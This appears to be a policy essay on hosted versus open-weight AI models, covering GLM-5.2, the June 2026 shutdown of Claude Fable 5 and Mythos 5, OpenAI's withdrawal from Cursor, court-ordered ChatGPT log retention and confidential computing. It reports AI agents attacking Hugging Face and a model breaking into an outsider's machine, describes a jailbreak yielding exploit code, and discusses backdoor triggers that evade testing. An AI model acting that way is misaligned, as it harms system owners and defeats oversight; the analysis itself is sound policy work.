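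Even if the result is right, it may not last, because Anthropic or OpenAI could buy or generate similar data and retake the lead, as The Decoder notes. A company that keeps its best data to itself would delay this, which is one reason Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI gives for running models in-house. He claims that some developers have used what they learned from customers' data to compete with their most successful customers. He doesn't name these developers, and his company sells models that customers can run themselves.

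The saving also depends on scale. At a fourteenth of the price, a company that spends $1.4 million a year on a hosted model would save about $1.3 million, which could cover several engineers and the experts who write the training examples. A company that spends $140,000 would save only about $130,000, which might not pay for one engineer. Privacy and continued access are stronger reasons for a smaller operator to run its own model, and it would probably have to pay extra for them.

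### When no developer can intervene

Everyone else who downloads GLM-5.2 has the same freedom that helped Hugging Face, because users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model or run it without any filter. Delangue argues that attackers already use AI agents and respect no guardrails, so defenders need the same tools. In early July the security company Sysdig had reported what it called the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent. But Delangue's argument applies much better to well-funded groups, which may manage with or without a particular model, than to less competent attackers, who may be able to attack only because somebody published a good model without effective restrictions.

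A developer can also correct a mistake in a hosted model for everyone at once. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage. If a similar tendency were found in GLM-5.2, Z.ai could publish a repaired version, but it could not make anybody install it. OpenMined notes that an order from the European Union's AI Office could not bring back copies people had already downloaded, either.

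Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to detect. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know whether its intruder was using a hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's own system, so outsiders could later use transcripts to work out why the agents had attacked. If a criminal had run the same attack with an open-weight model on a rented server, Hugging Face would probably have had only its own logs. No developer would have seen suspicious traffic or been able to close the account.

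OpenAI had those records and still let the attack run for days, so hosting a model doesn't make it safe by itself. The developer must also look for misuse and be willing to stop it. Once the weights are published, the developer can't see or stop misuse of private copies. This loss is greatest for models that can seriously harm strangers and small for models that can do only minor harm.

The US government has so far accepted this trade-off. In 2024, its National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended against restricting open weights, but kept the option of doing so where specific risks justified it. That was reasonable when open-weight models were weaker. To use that option in time, an agency will have to test new models' hacking ability before their weights are published, because a later restriction does little about the copies already in circulation.

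### What inspection can establish

An operator that runs GLM-5.2 can examine it but may still know little about how Z.ai trained it. Nvidia's description of the model lists the nature of its training data, and how Z.ai collected and labelled that data, as "Undisclosed". The description also lists "Yes" for whether there is provenance for all the training datasets. Z.ai may well have the records, but an operator cannot check them.

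A developer could in principle train a model to behave well until it meets a particular phrase, and then to write faulty code or leave something out of a report. Ordinary testing is bad at finding such triggers. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about three million years to try them all. There is no evidence that GLM-5.2 contains such a trigger, but its test results would look much the same if it did.

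Worries about Chinese models have drawn governments into this issue. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the government, found that use of Chinese models rose substantially after DeepSeek released R1 in 2025. OpenMined reports that the Trump administration began considering restrictions after that finding. Wider use is a good reason to test the models more thoroughly, but it is not evidence that they are dangerous. OpenMined also cites an analysis by Stanford HAI and DigiChina, which found that users can often remove Chinese models' censorship fairly easily, although deeper biases and preferences aligned with the state may remain. These may never affect an operator that asks the model only about malicious code, but they might affect a newspaper that uses it to summarise foreign affairs.

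Advocates of open weights reply that users can at least inspect the model. Anyone with a copy can test it as often as they like without the developer knowing the questions. Researchers can measure what happens inside it as it works, and thousands of them can compare findings. This is a strong reply to people who would rather trust a hosted model, because a hosted model's customers usually know no more about its training and cannot even be certain that the model hasn't changed since yesterday.

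Inspection works best for faults that show up in ordinary use, because many people will run into them. It works less well for faults that appear only with a rare trigger, because reading the weights means looking at hundreds of billions of numbers whose purpose nobody fully understands. Training records would help more, as they could show what the developer rewarded and which examples it used. METR and Apollo Research are now getting some of these records from OpenAI, though on OpenAI's terms. Operators of GLM-5.2 would need Z.ai to give an outsider the same access. EU law helps a little. Developers of open models must publish a summary of the content they trained on even if they qualify for the law's exemptions, and models that pose systemic risk do not qualify.

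In the meantime, operators can limit what a hidden fault could do. Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2 to read records on machines they controlled. If they also blocked the model's outgoing connections, it could not have sent the stolen credentials anywhere, even if its developer had wanted it to. It could still have misread the evidence or left something out. METR and Redwood Research had the same doubt about the AI agents that helped them in August. One remedy is to have a second model from another developer read a sample of the records. OpenMined warns that independently built models can share weaknesses, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. People should still check the most important entries by hand.

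## Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are switched off, June 2026

Hosted models refused much of Hugging Face's work in July, but the company still had access to them. A month earlier, Anthropic's customers had lost access to two models. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded within hours by switching both off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

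Anthropic had released the models three days before the order. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

### Whom the order covered

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the order. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once and require no public consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees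 in the United States.

The government's directive restricted foreign nationals' access to the models, and Anthropic cut off all its customers to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it this way, and CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* is also correct that the directive did not order a general shutdown. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the directive forced Anthropic to switch the models off "for everyone on Earth", which accurately describes the directive's effect but not its wording.

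Anthropic said it went further than the order because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The R Street Institute points out that people can open an account with little more than an email address and easily disguise their location. The order also covered people such as a foreign engineer working for an American company in San Francisco.

This explains the first evening well, but it explains the next two weeks less fully, since Anthropic could perhaps have used that time to ask some American customers to certify who was using the models. Reddie (2026) mentions in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But one wrong certificate would have put Anthropic in breach of a national security order, so its caution is understandable.

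### Is using a model an export?

An AI Kill Switch Act is pending in Congress, but in June the Commerce Department relied on export law. It cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation against diverting goods to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for the order, which also covered Canadians and Britons.

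A more basic difficulty is that users of a hosted model receive its answers but never its weights. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and many have relied on that advice since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members did not think BIS already had that power.

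The government could answer that access lets a foreign rival copy the model. In *distillation*, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese companies doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exempt finished software, although a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing the software a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

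*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government. Rozenshtein thinks the law could plausibly cover particular outputs, such as the information needed to build a cyberweapon. But Commerce's letter named the two models rather than any type of output, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop dangerous outputs. The order's legality therefore depends partly on how well the filters worked, and the government has published almost nothing about that.

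### The disputed jailbreak

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable, while Anthropic said it had seen only minor flaws that were already known. The two accounts are mostly compatible, although Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote that they cannot both be true (Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). Anthropic may have refused to withdraw the model because it thought the finding was trivial.

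The technical evidence favours Anthropic, though Anthropic produced most of it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic chose the tests, but several of the models are sold publicly, so Amazon or the government could have disproved the result fairly easily if it were wrong.

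Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a different part of the department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to. The government may have had better evidence than it disclosed, but outsiders have to take its word for that, as they do with a developer's claims about a model.

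### How access came back

Anthropic's customers got the models back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, all American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back the next day.

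S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, while Anthropic says that Commerce lifted the controls. The descriptions may differ because of what came with the reversal. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's letter of 30 June also mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to cooperate with officials on "protocols and standards" for later models. Mythos 5's international partners were still waiting when Fable 5 returned.

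Fable 5 also came back slightly changed. Anthropic admits that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A customer's software that worked well on 11 June could therefore have more of its requests sent to the weaker Opus 4.8 on 1 July.

Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). No American law required a developer to get approval, and President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary scheme for developers to show models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they stay out of the scheme. The threat of such limits makes the scheme largely compulsory in practice.

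### The case for a switch, and the case against

A government that can stop a dangerous model can also cut off a hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' records. A developer can do the same without relying on export law.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the government's case well. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreign attackers a serious new weapon, they should stop access first and settle the technical merits later, because access is easier to restore than a stolen database or a sabotaged power grid is to put right. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

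Krikorian replies that the shutdown added very little safety. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for an earlier Mythos model. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is more capable at this task, and the comparison didn't include Mythos 5. But Chinese developers also released two capable open-weight models around the time of the ban, so attackers had alternatives. Defenders lost a tool they were using. A single Firefox release had fixed 271 bugs found by the earlier Mythos model. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless.

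These arguments depend partly on how long the shutdown lasts. Suppose officials see a 1% chance that a jailbreak will lead to $10 billion of damage before the developer can fix it, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If a shutdown costs customers $20 million a day, it is justified for up to five days. If attackers could do 80% of the same damage with other models, the shutdown prevents only $20 million of expected damage and is justified for up to one day. The real figures are unknown, but the total cost of a shutdown rises every day, while most of the facts needed to judge the jailbreak should be available within a week.

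There is a good case for letting officials stop a hosted model in an evening, but not for letting them keep it off for weeks without giving reasons. A law could make an emergency order lapse after a few days unless the government published its grounds and an independent body agreed with them. Krikorian similarly asks for a stated threshold, written reasons and a way to contest the decision. Officials could say how serious a jailbreak was without revealing its details.

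### OpenAI gives notice to Cursor

Developers can also cut off access to their models. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular AI programming tool that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that OpenAI had a right to cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

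OpenAI had a clear commercial interest in the decision, although it did not present it as commercial. It sells a competing tool, Codex, and Cursor now belongs to the group that makes the rival Grok models. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as turning access to models into "a competitive instrument". OpenAI may sincerely distrust Musk's companies and also be glad to weaken a competitor. Knowing which motive mattered more wouldn't help customers plan, because they lose the model either way.

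| | Anthropic's customers, June | Cursor and its users, from August |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the decision | Commerce restricted foreigners; Anthropic cut off everyone | OpenAI |
| Notice | A few hours at most | 76 days, the most the contract provided for |
| What still worked | Every other Claude model | Models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceX; OpenAI's models through a user's own account |
| Recourse | Sue the government | Little, if the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel |

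Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and small Californian company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court to strike down the order. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it said was integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). TechSpot reports that Legion also said every day without the model was eroding its ability to survive. That sounds exaggerated, since the model had been on sale for only three days and Legion presumably used another one before then. Its legal argument is much stronger, but Commerce lifted the order a week after it sued, and litigation is too slow for any company to rely on to keep its service running.

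Cursor's users had more time but fewer rights than Cursor, because their contracts were with Cursor, not OpenAI. European law doesn't fill this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that European rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not customers whose provider stops serving them.

### Europe's dependence

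Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, said the suspension had affected customers in Britain and the United States and had raised the issue of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. The return of Mythos 5 was arguably more worrying for Europe than the shutdown, because American operators of critical infrastructure got it on 26 June, while partners abroad had to wait for further talks between Anthropic and the US government. In an emergency, a European power company might have needed the model just as badly.

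The June shutdown is a good example for Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, who argues that Europe should not have to import its AI. An order to an American developer would not have switched off a Mistral model running in France. But a customer using that model would still depend on Mistral, on any government that can give Mistral orders, and probably on American technology such as chips, which the United States can also restrict. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

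Others think Europe should build its products on whatever models are best and let others pay to train them. The June suspension supports this view. Most customers of Fable 5 could move to another model the same day, and an interruption of less than three weeks is a weak reason to spend billions on a European replacement. European suppliers don't automatically keep European customers either. Ecosia, the Berlin search engine, has moved away from Mistral. But the plan is vulnerable because it relies on other countries continuing to sell access or publish weights, and a long political dispute could end both at once.

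The cost of sovereignty depends on what people mean by it. Narayan pointed to the British government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, but that covers only one part of full independence and is little guide to the total cost. A proper estimate would include data centres, electricity, staff and a new model every few months, since a national model that is two years behind would be a poor substitute. It also matters who paid for the estimate, because a developer seeking public contracts has an incentive to understate the cost, and a foreign supplier to overstate it.

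Keeping essential services running is a much smaller goal. If a server with an open-weight model costs £1 million a year to run, including staff, the same £1.1 billion would give 220 hospitals or public agencies a fallback for five years, or more of them if they shared servers. Europe would still be behind at the frontier, but a foreign order could not stop those hospitals from reading their own records.

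### What continuity would have taken in June

The easiest protection was a *fallback model*, a second model that takes over when the main one stops. Opus 4.8 was an obvious choice, because the order did not cover it and Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to it. In Anthropic's own apps, new sessions moved to Opus 4.8 or the user's default model. But sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in errors, and so did requests from customers' own software. Operators therefore needed software that could redirect their requests automatically.

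It also needed to know beforehand that the other model was good enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every system that used the suspended models, and to check their promises to customers, data rules and testing requirements before switching. Suppose a hospital processes 5,000 records a day with a model that is right 94% of the time, and its fallback is right 90% of the time. After switching, it will get 500 records wrong each day instead of 300, so it needs enough staff to catch another 200 errors. A rehearsal would let the hospital find this out before it has to switch.

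This would have worked for most users of Fable 5, but less well for Mythos 5's partners, who used that model because ordinary ones were weaker at security work or refused to do it. It also wouldn't have helped Cursor, which was losing access to all of OpenAI's models under its contract.

A second supplier covers that case. In June, any operator that had already connected its systems to one could have switched, because GPT-5.5 was on sale throughout. But two American suppliers can both be restricted by the same government. On the day Commerce let some partners back onto Mythos 5, OpenAI said it would release GPT-5.6 Sol at first only to partners the administration had approved. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of a sudden cutoff in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.04%. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a government order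 that would stop both, the chance is about 1%, or 25 times as high. A supplier in another country would reduce this shared risk.

Contract terms would have done little to keep Fable 5 running, because no customer's contract with Anthropic could override the Commerce Department. They could still have secured a refund or help with moving to another model. Contract terms are more useful against a developer's own decisions, as Cursor's 76 days show. A careful operator would also ask for a fixed minimum notice period that survives a change of owner, and for the right to keep using a specific model version until that period ends.

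Nobody outside Anthropic could hold Fable 5's weights, but an operator already running an open-weight model on its own server in June could have kept working without permission from Anthropic or Commerce, probably with somewhat worse results. An operator that started setting one up on 13 June would have needed a server, a tested model and staff to run it, and Fable 5 might well have been back before the setup was finished.

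## ChatGPT logs under a court order, and who can see a user's data

A company can't undo a leak of its confidential records, whereas Anthropic's customers got Fable 5 back within three weeks. Customers of a hosted model have to trust the developer with whatever they send it, and the developer isn't always free to keep its promises about that data. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit to which the users were not parties.

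### What OpenAI had to keep

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. To prove this, the publishers wanted the logs of ChatGPT's answers. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, refused to make OpenAI save everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI still hadn't said it would, so she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025).

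OpenAI normally erases deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. It also removes business customers' requests from its API logs after 30 days (an API is the connection through which a company's own software uses a model). Under the order, a deleted chat still disappeared from the user's account, but OpenAI kept a copy in separate storage.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected users of ChatGPT Free and the paid Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without a no-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the university version, were exempt. Wang named no exemptions in her written order, but OpenAI says she excluded Enterprise at a hearing two weeks later.

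OpenAI (2025) objected that the publishers had no evidence of people deleting chats to hide copying, and that they could sample the tens of billions of other chats it had kept. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is a good reason to save a sample of deleted chats, but a much weaker reason to keep all of them for months, since nobody had shown that they contained more copied articles than the rest.

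The duty to save more data ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still has to keep what it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It may therefore still have a copy of a chat that a Canadian user deleted in June 2025. It must also keep saving data from accounts linked to 89 listed web domains, many of them small news sites. The company says only a small, audited legal and security team can open the saved data, and in October 2025 it said it was not handing the data to anyone "at this time".

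Suppose a company that sells legal research software sends OpenAI 2,000 prompts a day through the ordinary API. If OpenAI deletes each prompt after 30 days, it holds about 60,000 of the company's prompts at a time. While the order was in force, OpenAI would have kept another 272,000, which is 136 days' worth of prompts that it would otherwise have deleted. Some could contain details about law firms' clients, who may not know that OpenAI was involved.

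### What the publishers received

The conversations the publishers eventually got were not the deleted ones. They had asked for a sample of 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI offered 20 million. It later tried to hand over only the chats that a search showed to be relevant. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. In March Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more, from before OpenAI had a filter to stop its models reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, note that the two sides had not yet discussed privacy protections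 for this second batch.

OpenAI (2025) called the first order one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a federal trial court had ever approved. It said the publishers conceded that at most 0.006% of the 20 million chats, or 1,200, might support their case. It also argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. Users' chats can be as private as their email, so the comparison is fair to them. It is less fair to the publishers, who claim that ChatGPT's answers are themselves illegal copies, because the Gmail example involves no claim that Google wrote the emails. To measure how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, the publishers would also need chats in which it doesn't.

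Lee (2026) writes in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that Stein gave weight to users having "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. But users also submit information about their patients, employees and relatives, who did not choose to share it.

If OpenAI drew 20 million chats at random from 20 billion, each chat had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. A regular user with 700 stored chats would have had about an even chance that at least one was included. OpenAI removed names and other personal details before handing the chats over, and limited what the publishers could copy or print. Its first version contained over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per chat, and Wang found it unusable. A version with fewer redactions followed in January. There may be no level of redaction that satisfies everyone, because a rare illness, a small town and a job title can identify someone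 without a name, and masking all three can leave little to read.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. OpenAI had told users it was keeping their deleted chats against its will, but the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that it continued to delete chats after Wang's order, and that over a million chats chosen for the sample disappeared and had to be replaced. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't readily search its logs when it already had a searchable set of 78 million chats with personal details removed. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies breaking the order or misrepresenting its ability to search. A spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026).

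Anthropic also has this problem. In a separate copyright case, it offered to produce five million exchanges with its models without first filtering them for relevance. OpenAI complains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times and Wang both relied on that offer.

### What happens to a prompt

A bookkeeper at a dental clinic pastes the staff payroll into ChatGPT Plus and asks it to find errors. Her browser encrypts the text, so nobody on the network between her and OpenAI can read it. OpenAI's servers then decrypt it because the model needs readable text. Encrypting stored data protects it from someone who steals a disk, but a company that holds the keys can still read it.

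Automatic filters check the prompt and the answer for signs of misuse and can pass a suspicious conversation to a human reviewer. A payroll shouldn't trigger the filters, but they still have to process it to check.

OpenAI then stores the chat in the bookkeeper's history. Authorised staff can open chats for certain purposes, such as investigating abuse or answering a legal demand. Unless she has opted out, OpenAI may also use the chat to train future models. Deleting the chat after training removes the stored text but not whatever the model learned from it. The model would be unlikely to reproduce one clinic's payroll, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a single document's influence from a trained model.

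The default terms of OpenAI and Anthropic are broadly similar. The table gives them as they stood in late 2025.

| Service | How long the developer keeps conversations | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT Team | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Not by default |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu | As long as the customer's administrator chooses, then up to 30 days | Not by default |
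| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in logs; longer for some features that save data | Not by default |
| OpenAI API with no retention | Not stored | No |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Only if the user allows it |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Not by default |

Both companies keep data beyond their default periods when the law requires it. Anthropic's terms also let it keep conversations for up to two years if its safety filters flag them, and the filters' scores for up to seven years. A developer can attach new terms to a new model. In June 2026, Anthropic made 30 days of data retention a condition of using Fable 5.

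Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". That is too harsh on chat history, which many people want, but it applies better to keeping chats for years by default. OpenAI could instead let chats expire unless the user chose to save them. The 20 million chats came from those that users had not deleted.

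### Ways to narrow what the developer sees

A *no-retention contract* requires the developer to discard each prompt and answer after processing. In 2025 such contracts protected some of OpenAI's API customers, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. The customer still has to trust that the developer keeps no copy, and the text is readable while the model processes it. A court might also order an AI company to start logging prompts it had promised to discard. In 2007 a federal court in California made a similar order, requiring the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to save visitor data that had existed only in its server's temporary memory.

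Large customers can also use a model through their own account with a cloud company. The developer supplies the model, the cloud company runs it, and the customers' existing controls cover storage and access. The developer may then never see the prompts. But the cloud company processes them in readable form, so customers must give it much of the trust they would otherwise place in the developer. Courts can also issue orders to the cloud company, and customers should check whether it sends flagged prompts to the developer for review.

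In *isolated on-site deployment*, the developer installs its model on machines in the customer's building that have no outside connection. This resembles running an open-weight model, except that the developer still owns the weights and the customer may be unable to inspect or alter them. A customer that controls the network can check that no data leaves through it, but still has to watch what visiting engineers carry out and trust that each update does what the developer claims. A developer may be reluctant to offer its best model this way, because anyone who broke into the machines could steal the weights.

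*Confidential computing* is meant to keep data secret from the company that runs the server. The processor encrypts a section of memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so the company's administrators cannot read it, even with full control of the rest of the machine. The same protection has to cover the graphics processors that run the model.

| Arrangement | Who else can read the data | What the customer takes on trust | Can the developer detect misuse? |
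|---|---|---|---|
| No-retention contract | Developer, during processing | That no copy survives and no court orders one | Only as it happens |
| Customer's cloud account | Cloud company, during processing | The cloud company's controls and staff | Through the cloud company, if at all |
| Isolated on-site deployment | Nobody, unless data leaves with staff or equipment | Updates and visiting engineers | No |
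| Confidential computing | Nobody, if it works | The chip maker, the approved software and the building's security | Only what the approved software reports |

### Remote attestation, step by step

Confidential computing would be worth little if a customer had to take the operator's word that it was switched on. *Remote attestation* lets the customer's own software check before it sends anything. Suppose the dental clinic's payroll program wants to use a model on a protected server:

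1. The program sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
2. The server's processor has already measured the software it loaded at start-up. The measurement is a *hash*, a short code calculated from the software. Changing one character of the software changes the code completely.
3. The protected software creates a pair of encryption keys. The public key locks data, and only the private key, which never leaves protected memory, can unlock it.
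4. The processor puts the measurement, the random number and the public key into a report. It signs the report with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
5. The payroll program checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It makes sure that the random number is the one it sent, since an old report could describe software that the server no longer runs. Then it compares the measurement with a list of versions it accepts.
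6. If everything matches, it locks the payroll with the public key and sends it. If anything differs, it sends nothing.

The check establishes that a genuine chip is running a particular piece of software, but not that the software is trustworthy. A program that copies every prompt to a disk also has a measurement, and the clinic would accept the program if somebody had put that measurement on the list. So somebody has to read the source code, build the software from it and confirm that the result has the same measurement. A small clinic can't do this, but it could rely on an outside auditor. This is one case where user control and third-party checking depend on each other.

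Developers also update their software often, and each update changes the measurement. If the clinic lets the developer add new versions to the list, it has to trust the developer again. A public record of every approved version would help, because the developer couldn't give one customer a special version without leaving evidence.

Attestation would have made an order like Wang's harder to carry out quietly. If a court told a developer to start saving prompts, the developer would have to change the software, the measurement would no longer match, and the clinic's program would stop sending data. The court could still get anything the approved software had saved outside protected memory.

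The hardware can also fail. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD machines. These included keys that Intel processors use for attestation, and someone with such a key can sign a false attestation report. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most criminals don't have but the company that owns the building does. Confidential computing is therefore good protection against a curious administrator or a network intruder, but weaker against a cloud company determined to see the data.

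### Logs catch misuse and expose customers

The less a developer sees of its customers' data, the less misuse it can detect, and an open-weight developer can't detect any misuse of private copies of its model.

Keeping records longer preserves evidence of misuse but exposes more user data. Anthropic's model broke into an outsider's machine in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered this in August when it went through old test records. If the company had deleted those records after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone by the end of February. A customer's misuse of a model could easily go unnoticed for just as long. But keeping every customer's data for eight months would leave about eight times as much of it within reach of thieves, employees and courts as a 30-day rule would.

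A compromise is to run the misuse filter inside the protected environment and release only the conversations it flags. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to people planning attacks. The filter flags 90 of those and 0.1% of the innocent accounts (about 1,000). Reviewers could then see conversations from about 1,090 accounts instead of all million. This would greatly improve privacy, but more than nine out of ten of the people whose conversations were read would have done nothing wrong, and the developer would have no record of the ten attackers the filter missed.

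Customers could fill part of that gap by keeping complete logs themselves and opening them after an incident. This would work for a bank whose employee misused a model, but not when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker would delete the logs.

How much a developer needs to see should therefore depend on what the model can do. If a model summarises payrolls, missed misuse does little harm, and keeping no logs is a sensible default. A short retention period is easier to defend for a model that can break into well-defended networks, because the people it could be used against have a real interest in somebody keeping records. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 fits this reasoning, but it applied to every customer of the model, including those with nothing to do with hacking. For a hospital with strict rules on patient records, an independent body could have held the logs and released them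 only after a serious alert, with the same protection against misuse. No major developer offers this arrangement as standard.

### Do developers learn their customers' business?

Arthur Mensch claimed that some developers use their customers' data to compete with them. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to companies and governments, had already made similar remarks. In its AI manifesto, quoted by The Decoder, Palantir warns that companies that let others control their weights lose their "alpha", or competitive edge, to somebody else.

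Both men profit if customers believe this. The Decoder considers Mistral's models weaker than the best American ones on raw performance, so control is much of what Mistral has to offer. Palantir's software helps organisations use AI on their own data. In The Decoder's account, neither man gives an example of a developer using a customer's data to compete with that customer.

It is hard to dispute that developers could do this. Under default terms, they keep business customers' prompts for weeks, and OpenAI appears able to search such data. The publishers' court papers cite testimony that, soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples in the Times's complaint. A company has good grounds to look for evidence about a lawsuit against it, and the search doesn't show whether OpenAI copies customers' products. But it does mean that customers are relying on the developer's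 rules rather than on any technical barrier.

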